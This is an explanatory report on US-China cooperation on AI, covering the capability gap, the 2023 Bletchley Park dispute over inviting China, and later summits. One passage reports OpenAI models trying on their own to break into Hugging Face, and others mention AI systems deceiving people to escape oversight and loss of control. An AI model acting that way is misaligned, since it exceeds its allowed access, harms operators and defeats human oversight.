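# Whether US-China Cooperation on AI Can Be Sustained

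## The two countries and the kinds of cooperation in question

The United States and China, the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), are rivals in the field. Both governments see the technology as a source of wealth and military strength, and the US government restricts the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. But the two countries also cooperate on AI. Their diplomats hold talks about it, their scientists write papers together, and groups of researchers and former officials meet privately to discuss how the technology could go wrong.

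People disagree about whether US-China cooperation on AI can last and whether it should. The disagreement became public in 2023, when Britain invited China to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Supporters of including China say some dangers from AI will affect everyone, whoever builds the system. Opponents say a rival will use any opening to catch up. Both arguments depend on who is ahead, by how much, and what the two countries do together.

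### Who is ahead

The strongest publicly available AI model in early December 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that it set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. The strongest Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means that Moonshot has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. The leading American models are closed, so customers use them over the internet and never get the weights.

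Analysts usually express the gap between two models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first publicly available closed model to match the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days before 3 December, which put Kimi about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and this method adds a day to it every day until a better open model comes out.

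Most other estimates of China's lag are longer. Epoch AI found that every frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over those years, ranging from four to 14. On the same index, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but that figure is for open-weight models from any country.

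The size of the lag depends a good deal on the test, and in cybersecurity it is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was level with the closed models of six to seven months before. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes released a joint study of an earlier Moonshot model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests used 41 flaws in the engine of Google's Chrome browser and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

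The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public data and eight to ten months behind on tests with private data. This is probably because developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. If so, the private-data figure is more accurate, and the three-month estimate for Kimi may be too low.

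Some of the organizations measuring the gap between American and Chinese models have a stake in the result. The American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put another Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from April 2026. DeepSeek, its developer, had presented it as roughly level with the American models of the time. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's data show the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis's data show it holding fairly steady.

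Chinese state media prefer to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent of performance. Such percentages mean very little because they depend on the index used. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8 percent below Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that on another index from the same firm, the two models score 47 and 65, a difference of 28 percent.

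President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He cited no measurement, and his estimate is longer than any of the 2026 figures above. He may have had unreleased models in mind. Raschka notes that labs could have reached Kimi's scores earlier with models they kept private. But Chinese labs may also be holding models back, so counting unreleased models probably adds less to the American lead than it first seems to. For publicly available models, most of the evidence is consistent with a lead of three to eight months.

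The lead could well change. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it may reach nine months, because Washington is closing off the foreign data centres where Chinese labs rent American chips and American labs are making distillation harder. (Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy abilities without access to the original's internals.) But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, calculated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind and improving faster than closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that few of the people who download the best open models have the hardware to run them. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology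 gap with US* (2026).

Many Americans still believe that China is winning. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that they confuse the ability of the best models with other things, such as talent, electricity, data and how widely people use AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The spending gap is smaller. A Chinese research team projected AI spending in 2026 of about $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

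Qian also asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. That is a problem for anyone who hopes a comfortable lead will make the United States more willing to cooperate.

### Shared dangers and rival interests

Some dangers are much the same whichever country leads in AI. Anyone can download GLM-5.3. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, Epoch AI had the model attack six versions of Firefox, and it built working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A criminal in any country could try the same on people in any other. Built-in safeguards don't help much with open models, because users can remove them, as Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes.

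Accidents also cross borders. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. Hugging Face stopped them, though The Decoder says it took real effort. Many safety researchers worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system copies or improves itself and people can no longer stop or correct it. That would harm both countries, whichever one had built the system.

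On other matters, most clearly military advantage but also market share, one side's gain is the other's loss. Export controls, the American rules that require a licence to supply advanced chips to China, are meant to preserve an American lead, so China cannot welcome them. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation of American models. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies are getting cheaply what their American competitors spent a great deal to develop.

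Trump drew a general rule from the American lead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The rule is hard to dispute for chips and model designs, but less convincing for safety. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the case to show that a leader can share technology out of self-interest. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war that killed Americans, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

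Clear cases like this one are less common in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models both better behaved and more capable. Tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. So cooperation on safety can help a rival or expose a secret, even when everyone means well. Opponents of including China are right to raise these risks, though the risks vary a lot by type of work.

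### What counts as cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or goals and pursue them separately. Their example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but undertook no joint work. In collaboration, the parties work together on a task, as when the American and British AI safety institutes ran a joint testing exercise.

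Scholars do not agree on these terms, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, but the distinction is useful because some kinds of cooperation require each side to reveal much more than others. A minister can sign a statement without revealing anything. A joint test gives both sides a result they can use, but each has to let the other see something of how it works.

Talks between the two countries also differ in who takes part. In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, participants represent their governments and can make commitments for them. They also need their leaders' permission to meet, and a leader can withdraw it to show displeasure. In unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, scientists, former officials and scholars speak only for themselves. They cannot make binding commitments, but they can raise ideas that no serving diplomat could, and they can keep meeting while their governments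 are not speaking. Their agreements matter only if someone in power later takes them up.

### Who takes part

Governments cooperate in two main ways. In multilateral forums, such as the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park and the bodies of the United Nations, the United States and China sit among many other states, often with companies and scientists present. These forums mostly yield declarations, but not only those: 30 countries, the United States and China among them, contributed to an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI in May 2024. The other way is for the two governments to talk directly. AI reached the agenda of a meeting between the two presidents only in 2023. Officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments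 agreed to set up an AI incident channel, by which either could warn the other of a serious event. (The White House now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Chinese texts still say AI.)

Expert dialogues bring together senior researchers and policy specialists from both countries. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. At their meeting in Venice, they chose verification as a subject for joint work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, its training or its hardware without having to trust whoever makes it. Building verification methods would be AI safety research, the technical work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, or of testing whether they are. Universities, companies and government institutes all do this research.

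Most cooperation is ordinary research. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest foreign partner. They are mainly university scientists who want a colleague's expertise, and they may not consider geopolitics at all. There is less cooperation on safety, where most American papers have no foreign co-author. Companies have also taken part. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that helped AI developers everywhere.

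Much of this cooperation depends on conferences. Researchers submit papers to them, review each other's work and meet future co-authors. Scientific associations run the large ones, so a private organiser subject to its own country's law can end up deciding whether scientists from the other country may take part.

Bucknall and colleagues found that the US and Chinese governments cooperate far less than the two countries' academics and companies do. The most common kind of cooperation draws the least political attention and only indirectly addresses the dangers that worry governments.

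### What "sustained" means

Cooperation between rivals should count as sustained if it passes three tests. A single meeting is little evidence of sustained cooperation, and so is a long series of meetings that produces no results.

Sustained cooperation has to continue after a political shock, such as a new round of tariffs, a spying scandal or a tightening of the chip rules. Sessions can be postponed, as long as the same people or their successors meet again later. Working-level groups may help, because officials with a standing task have a reason to meet even when relations between the two presidents are poor. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the September 2026 summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the countries more durable.

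Cooperation also has to produce something an outsider can check, such as a published paper, a test that others can repeat, or a hotline that both sides have shown to work. A declaration counts only if its commitments are specific enough that an outsider could tell if a signatory broke them. This requirement is hard for diplomacy to meet but easy for science, because scientific work normally results in a published paper.

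Finally, the cooperation has to survive a change of government. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so all the changes since then have been in the United States. Cooperation that began in 2023 or 2024, under Joe Biden, meets this test if it continued under Donald Trump.

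## The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley Park in 2023

The first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had announced it in June and had said it would be open to "like-minded" countries, which seemed to rule out China.

### How Britain came to invite China

Some British politicians wanted China at the summit from the start. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, argued in August that it "ought to be" there, though he accepted that tension between Washington and Beijing would keep military uses of AI off the agenda, as UKTN (2023) reported. Tobias Ellwood, the Conservative chair of the Commons Defence Committee, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted every country involved early. But Air Street Press, the publication of a London investment firm, cited reports that the European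 Union, the United States and Japan had objected to inviting China.

The decision became much more awkward in September 2023, when news came out that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher said he was completely innocent. LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* reports that Sunak confronted China's premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in India. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a "threat", but Sunak would go no further than "epoch-defining challenge", HuffPost UK reported.

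On 19 September, about a week after the news broke, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. He argued that the government could not protect the British public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reports that Sunak's spokesman avoided the question when journalists asked whether China now counted as like-minded. The spokesman called China an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public.

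Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had already told the Daily Mail that China should stay away because it was not part of the "free world". "Engaging with them only makes us look weak," he said. He later said the government's policy smelled of appeasement.

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The same day, his predecessor, Liz Truss, published a letter asking him to withdraw China's invitation. In extracts printed in City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, Truss wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that it had used technology to oppress millions. She added that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything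 agreed at such a summit.

Truss also pointed out that Oliver Dowden, by then Sunak's deputy, had ordered the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks in 2020. She thought the same caution should have applied to Bletchley. The comparison is weak because Huawei's equipment would have carried British phone and internet traffic for years, whereas a conference delegate hears only what the other delegates choose to tell him. Dowden told the Financial Times that he was clear about the security risks from China but did not think "meaningful multilateralism" was possible without it.

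Not all of the party's critics of China sided with Truss. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher policy towards Beijing, calling the invitation "broadly good news". He thought China might well watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he didn't want to exclude it before the conversation had started.

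The minister for AI, Jonathan Berry (Lord Camrose), tried to reassure the critics by limiting what China would get. In *UK minister*, a City A.M. interview from the week of the summit, he said the talks were about safety and "absolutely not" about advancing the technology, which Britain would share only with its allies. This rule is sensible for a meeting of ministers, who don't bring technical secrets with them, but harder to apply to laboratory work, because some safety methods also make models more capable.

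### The case for inviting China

Supporters gave several reasons, which fit together into one argument:

1. Some of the harm from advanced AI would cross borders, whoever built the system.
2. China is a leading developer, and export controls will probably only delay its most dangerous models.
3. Safety rules that a leading developer ignores leave everyone exposed, so rules that work must eventually cover China.
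4. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, the two clubs of mostly rich democracies where Western governments often discuss such rules, and the United Nations moves slowly.
5. Governments are more likely to keep rules that they helped to write, and in 2023 China was still working out its policy on advanced AI.
6. So Britain should invite China to the first summit rather than a later one.

Ministers relied mostly on the first three points. Camrose warned in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023) that snubbing China could produce a "bipolar world" with two approaches to the gravest risks. In NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, compared AI to climate change, where countries achieve little by acting alone. The comparison probably understates her case, because a country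 that cuts its emissions does some good even if others refuse to, whereas one badly controlled AI system could do harm everywhere, however careful other countries had been.

The fourth and fifth points come from *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim. It draws on a small expert workshop that their organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), held before the summit without government involvement. Several participants thought Bletchley might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. They expected China to resist principles that Western states had started to draft without it, and they feared that Chinese policy would soon lose its "plasticity" and become harder to influence.

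Hardly any opponents disputed that AI could do harm across borders or that China was a leading developer. These facts make a good case that safety rules need China's compliance, but not that inviting China to a summit would help secure it. Supporters also had to show that governments keep the rules they help write, and they had little evidence for this. Fynn Heide, a GovAI researcher and workshop participant, argued that the summit could influence China for the better. Garfinkel and Heim also noted that prominent Chinese academics had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, though academics do not set Chinese policy.

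It is also unclear how much of China's AI policy was still undecided. Horsfall points out in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that China had regulated AI faster than the United States, the European Union or Britain. It already had rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and chatbots. Those rules mostly covered what AI systems could show the public, so China's policy on the most extreme risks may well have been less settled.

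Supporters had another argument that did not depend on China's good faith. Huw Roberts, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote to the Financial Times that China was ahead of Britain and the United States in regulating AI and that Britain could learn from its experience. Chinese attendance would also help Britain by making the summit more significant. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that several G7 leaders were going to miss the summit, which threatened Britain's hopes of leading the world on AI governance.

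### The case against

Air Street Press made the fullest case against the invitation. Together with the objections of Truss, Duncan Smith and one dissenter at the GovAI workshop, it comes to this:

1. The Chinese government regulates AI mainly to keep political control, so it means something different by "safety".
2. It has broken international commitments and tried to bend technical standards its way, so it would probably ignore what it signed and weaken what it helped to draft.
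3. A seat at the summit would give it respectability, and perhaps time to catch up, at almost no cost.
4. Other delegates would speak less freely with Chinese officials in the room.
5. So democracies should first agree among themselves.

Good evidence supports the claim about political control. China's draft and final rules on AI-generated content contain many political requirements. Its 2022 regulation on synthetic media refers to "correct political direction", and its rules for generative AI require content to reflect "Socialist Core Values". Air Street Press quotes Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who says the overriding aim of China's early rules on algorithms was to make the technology serve the Communist Party's agenda, above all its control of information.

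But a government can censor chatbots and still not want terrorists to use them to build biological weapons. We can infer little from the censorship rules about how Beijing regards weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which were the main subjects at Bletchley. The rules are, however, a reason to watch the wording of any agreement, because a government could sign a text that refers only to "safe" AI and continue censoring chatbots.

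Air Street Press also raises a concern about competence. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describe a habit of "disaster amnesia" in the Chinese Communist Party. Officials covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for four months and suppressed doctors' early warnings about Covid-19. This seems a more serious problem for cooperation than censorship, because a promise to warn other countries about AI accidents is of little use if local officials hide accidents from their superiors.

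Air Street Press argues that China still violates the market-opening commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. It also cites China's conduct on standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. China tried to move decisions about the internet to the ITU from bodies in which companies and engineers also have a say. Huawei promoted a new internet protocol at the ITU that would have let network operators inspect and block what people send. Chinese officials also allegedly made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted as instructed.

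These are real grounds for suspicion, but Air Street Press concedes that many of these efforts had so far failed because democracies rallied to stop them. Democracies could stop them because they belonged to the same organisations as China. The Bletchley summit, unlike the ITU, took no votes and set no standards, so China had much less to capture there. The objection would be stronger against a permanent body with power over AI, and some advocates of global governance did want Bletchley to lead to one.

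The objection that the invitation would make Beijing look respectable is harder to answer. Beijing has used AI to repress the Uighurs in Xinjiang, and it benefits from a photograph of its vice minister beside Western ministers at a summit on responsible AI. Britain could have prevented this only by leaving China out. Supporters therefore had to argue that China should be invited despite this benefit to Beijing, and Sunak more or less did when he said that inviting China was the right thing to do even if it was not the easy thing.

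One person at the GovAI workshop thought a Chinese presence would also discourage other participants from speaking candidly and lead to more disagreement. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller groups could meet separately, which would partly solve the problem.

The two sides were closer on China's likely behaviour than they appeared. Horsfall accepts that Truss "may well" be right about China not keeping its word, but still thinks Sunak was right to invite it. Seely expected some bad faith too. They disagreed about whether talks are worth having with a government that may not comply. The summit's modesty weakens both cases, because a meeting that shares no models and passes no rules can't do much of the damage opponents feared or do much to bind China.

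### Chinese scientists and extreme risks

On 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech and Truss's letter, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, was a co-author, as were several other Chinese academics. The paper called for tighter regulation of advanced AI and asked big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

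Yao had also helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park, another English country house, earlier that month. Its participants called for joint action in a statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

The paper surprised some observers, because people in China rarely expressed such worries and the authorities tend not to welcome petitions. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Drexel said he wouldn't be surprised if the Chinese authors had cleared their plans with officials first. If they had, he thought, Beijing might be worried about advanced AI, or it might see some other advantage in talking about safety. At the very least, the talks could give China's own developers more time.

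Drexel was guessing about the official approval, and his two explanations could both be true. The paper shows that some senior Chinese scientists meant the same thing by AI safety as their Western colleagues, which counts against the opponents' first premise. It is weaker evidence about the state's motives, because Yao could sincerely fear extreme risks while the officials who let him publish cared mostly about China's reputation.

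### Narrow cooperation between rivals

Henshall also asked Drexel and Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whether the summit could lead to real cooperation between the United States and China. Trager thought the two countries could work together on shared interests without becoming friends. His example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported even though their relations were poor.

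Drexel doubted that even narrow cooperation would work. He said American diplomats often try to separate shared problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry, but in their experience China "chronically subordinates" these problems to its manoeuvring against the United States. He also thought Washington had made cooperation less likely by declaring "something close to economic war" on China through its chip restrictions, which it had tightened two weeks before the summit.

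Trager's example shows that enemies can cooperate, but it was an easier case than AI. The treaty mostly stopped other countries from getting nuclear weapons and placed few limits on the two superpowers, whereas rules for the most capable AI systems would restrict the United States and China themselves. Drexel acknowledged that his evidence reflects American perceptions. Chinese diplomats might well complain that Washington asks for help with shared problems while it tries to hold back China's technology.

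Events in the weeks before the summit gave some support to both Trager and Drexel. Chatham House thought the new chip rules might lead China to withdraw at the last minute, and Sunak admitted that he could not be certain it would come. China attended anyway, as Trager would have predicted. But on 18 October, the day after Washington tightened the rules, Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for international cooperation and opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". Beijing had put its complaint about chips into its own proposal for governing AI, which is the kind of linkage Drexel described.

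Drexel and Trager also disagreed about export controls. Drexel thought China might cooperate more if its leaders believed the controls had put the American lead out of reach, since strict international rules would then slow the United States down. Trager doubted that export controls would be enough in the long run and wanted several kinds of talks to continue alongside them.

### Claims that later events could test

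Drexel's claim about linkage is the easiest to test, using the record of meetings between the US and Chinese governments since 2023. If he was right, Beijing will suspend or water down AI safety talks when it is angry about something else, such as chips, tariffs or Taiwan, whereas Trager's view implies that at least some talks will continue through such disputes.

So far, events have not supported the idea that Bletchley was the only chance to include China. British and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Britain's Labour government was continuing an engagement with China on AI that had begun under Sunak's Conservatives. China also gained a body that could discuss the most extreme risks with foreigners. According to the Carnegie Endowment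 (2025), a group of internationally connected Chinese policy experts developed it after the Bletchley summit and the founding of the first American and British safety institutes.

Supporters can reply that these openings exist because Britain invited China in 2023. That is hard to check because nobody knows what would have happened without the invitation. But the Carnegie account lends some support to Heide's view that the summit could influence China. It also lends some support to opponents, because in that account AI safety had become a legitimate concern in Beijing but ranked below economic growth.

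Truss's prediction that China would break its word can be tested only if China makes a specific promise, which a vague declaration does not contain. The claim that China would use talks to buy time is even harder to check. Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since 2023, when Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes did worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese. But investment, talent and distillation could all explain that progress, and a two-day summit probably contributed little. Later events are also unlikely to settle how much respectability China gained or whether the gain mattered.

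### What China did at the summit

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening session on 1 November and shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Wu said China was willing to talk about AI safety with all sides and to help build an international framework. He called for a risk-based testing system and for AI to always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

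Much of this would have suited any of the Western ministers present, but other parts of the speech served China's interests. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which helped Chinese developers and which some in the West had begun to see as dangerous. He also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip restrictions. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation promoted Xi's new initiative and asked for developing countries to have a bigger say.

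Representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit alongside Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also attended.

Later that day, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Some reports gave the total as 29 countries because they counted the EU as one. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories agreed that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

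The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop policies to deal with them, working together "as appropriate". They also agreed to support an international network of research on AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The declaration contains no limits on any model, no deadlines for national policies and no way to check what a government has done. It also lets approaches differ with "national circumstances", so a government could do very little and still claim to comply.

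The declaration was a modest result, coordination rather than collaboration, but it counts against the view that China would accept only its own idea of safety. China signed a text about catastrophic misuse and loss of control that does not mention social stability or socialist values. The text also refers to human rights and fundamental freedoms, which supports Truss's suspicion that China signs agreements it does not intend to honour.

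Accounts conflict over China's participation in the second day. Forrest and Devlin had reported in advance that Britain would not invite China to it. Wu was missing from the official photograph, and a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. But on 3 November China's science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. A commentary from the University of Southampton, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), places him in the closed-door meetings of government leaders. Horsfall writes that Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to one meeting about safety and security risks.

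The official programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), offers a way to reconcile these accounts. Two sets of talks ran in parallel on 2 November. Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met ministers from the other countries to agree next steps. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from Sunak's session, does not name China, so Wu most likely joined the ministers' talks rather than Sunak's session. He may conceivably have attended both, since the statement lists those who endorsed it and not necessarily everyone present. Either way, he was at Bletchley on the second day, and China was not part of the agreement on testing.

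Britain never gave a clear reason for China's absence from that agreement. Dowden had said on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions where like-minded countries were working together. Reuters mentions two other possible reasons, that Britain wanted to present a united front when China did not back the testing plan and that Wu was junior to the other participants. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the plan. It is unclear whether Britain kept China out, China refused to join, or both.

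The testing plan was the summit's most practical result and, unlike the declaration, provided for collaboration. Ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies, none of them Chinese, to work together on testing new models before and after release, including for dangers to national security. The governments planned to develop shared methods, exchange staff and, when safe, share results with other countries where companies would release the models.

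China did join the other countries in supporting a scientific report on the most advanced AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that all the countries present welcomed the report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead, while only "a number of" them agreed to the testing plan. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), ministers discussed the report in one of Donelan's sessions on the second day and asked countries to nominate people to its advisory panel.

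Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". China's signature proved him right about the agreement. It doesn't settle whether he should have invited China, because neither Truss nor Duncan Smith had said that China would refuse to sign.

The summit's outcomes did not follow Camrose's distinction between safety and innovation either. Testing models for dangerous abilities is safety work, and Wu had called for a testing system in his speech, yet the plan for joint testing covered only Britain's allies and partners. China was included in the declaration and the scientific report, but not in work that would have required governments to show one another how they tested models. In May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU issued a further statement on safety science in Seoul, again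 without China (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024).

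## International forums since 2023: where China takes part and where it does not

After Bletchley Park, governments held three more AI summits, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and China took some part in each. Chinese and American experts both serve on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. But China does not belong to the network of government institutes that test AI models together, and in July 2026 it launched an international organisation of its own.

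### The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit of May 2024 opened with a leaders' session on 21 May. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, but not China. A larger group of ministers met the next day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed an agreement to work out thresholds for "severe risk", the point at which an AI system becomes too dangerous without further safeguards, and to write joint guidelines for testing. The Independent reported that such risks could include help with chemical or biological weapons and systems that deceive people to escape oversight. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreement.

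China did not sign the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which was more specific than the agreement China had signed at Bletchley six months earlier. The signatories include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, so the statement was not limited to democracies. China may have disliked the text, or other governments may have settled it without China.

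China was among the roughly 60 countries that signed the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. France and India chaired the summit, and much of the agenda was about investment and jobs. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who far outranked the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley. JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and he warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

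A year later, in New Delhi, both countries endorsed the closing declaration, as did most of the governments present. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and the total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the declaration's seven themes. One is secure and trusted systems, and the others include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and job skills. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation and said during the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still support the declaration because it contains no concrete commitments.

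| Summit and text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024: leaders' declaration | Signed | Not at the leaders' session |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025: closing statement | Vice president attended, did not sign | Vice premier attended, signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026: declaration | White House science adviser attended, endorsed | Endorsed |

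The United States and China have both backed two summit texts, one at Bletchley and one in New Delhi. Neither text contains a promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a government has broken it.

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. This shift weakens the case supporters made in 2023 for inviting China, which was that rules against catastrophic accidents would fail without it. Hosts of a summit that writes no such rules may still want China there as a large economy and a source of cheap AI models, but those are ordinary commercial reasons. The shift also weakens the case against inviting China, since delegates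 who discuss investment have few safety secrets to reveal.

The sequence of events doesn't support the objection that China's presence weakened the summits. Ministers agreed the most specific text, on severe risks, at a meeting that China attended. Safety became a lower priority in Paris, where France was the host and the American vice president did not want to discuss it.

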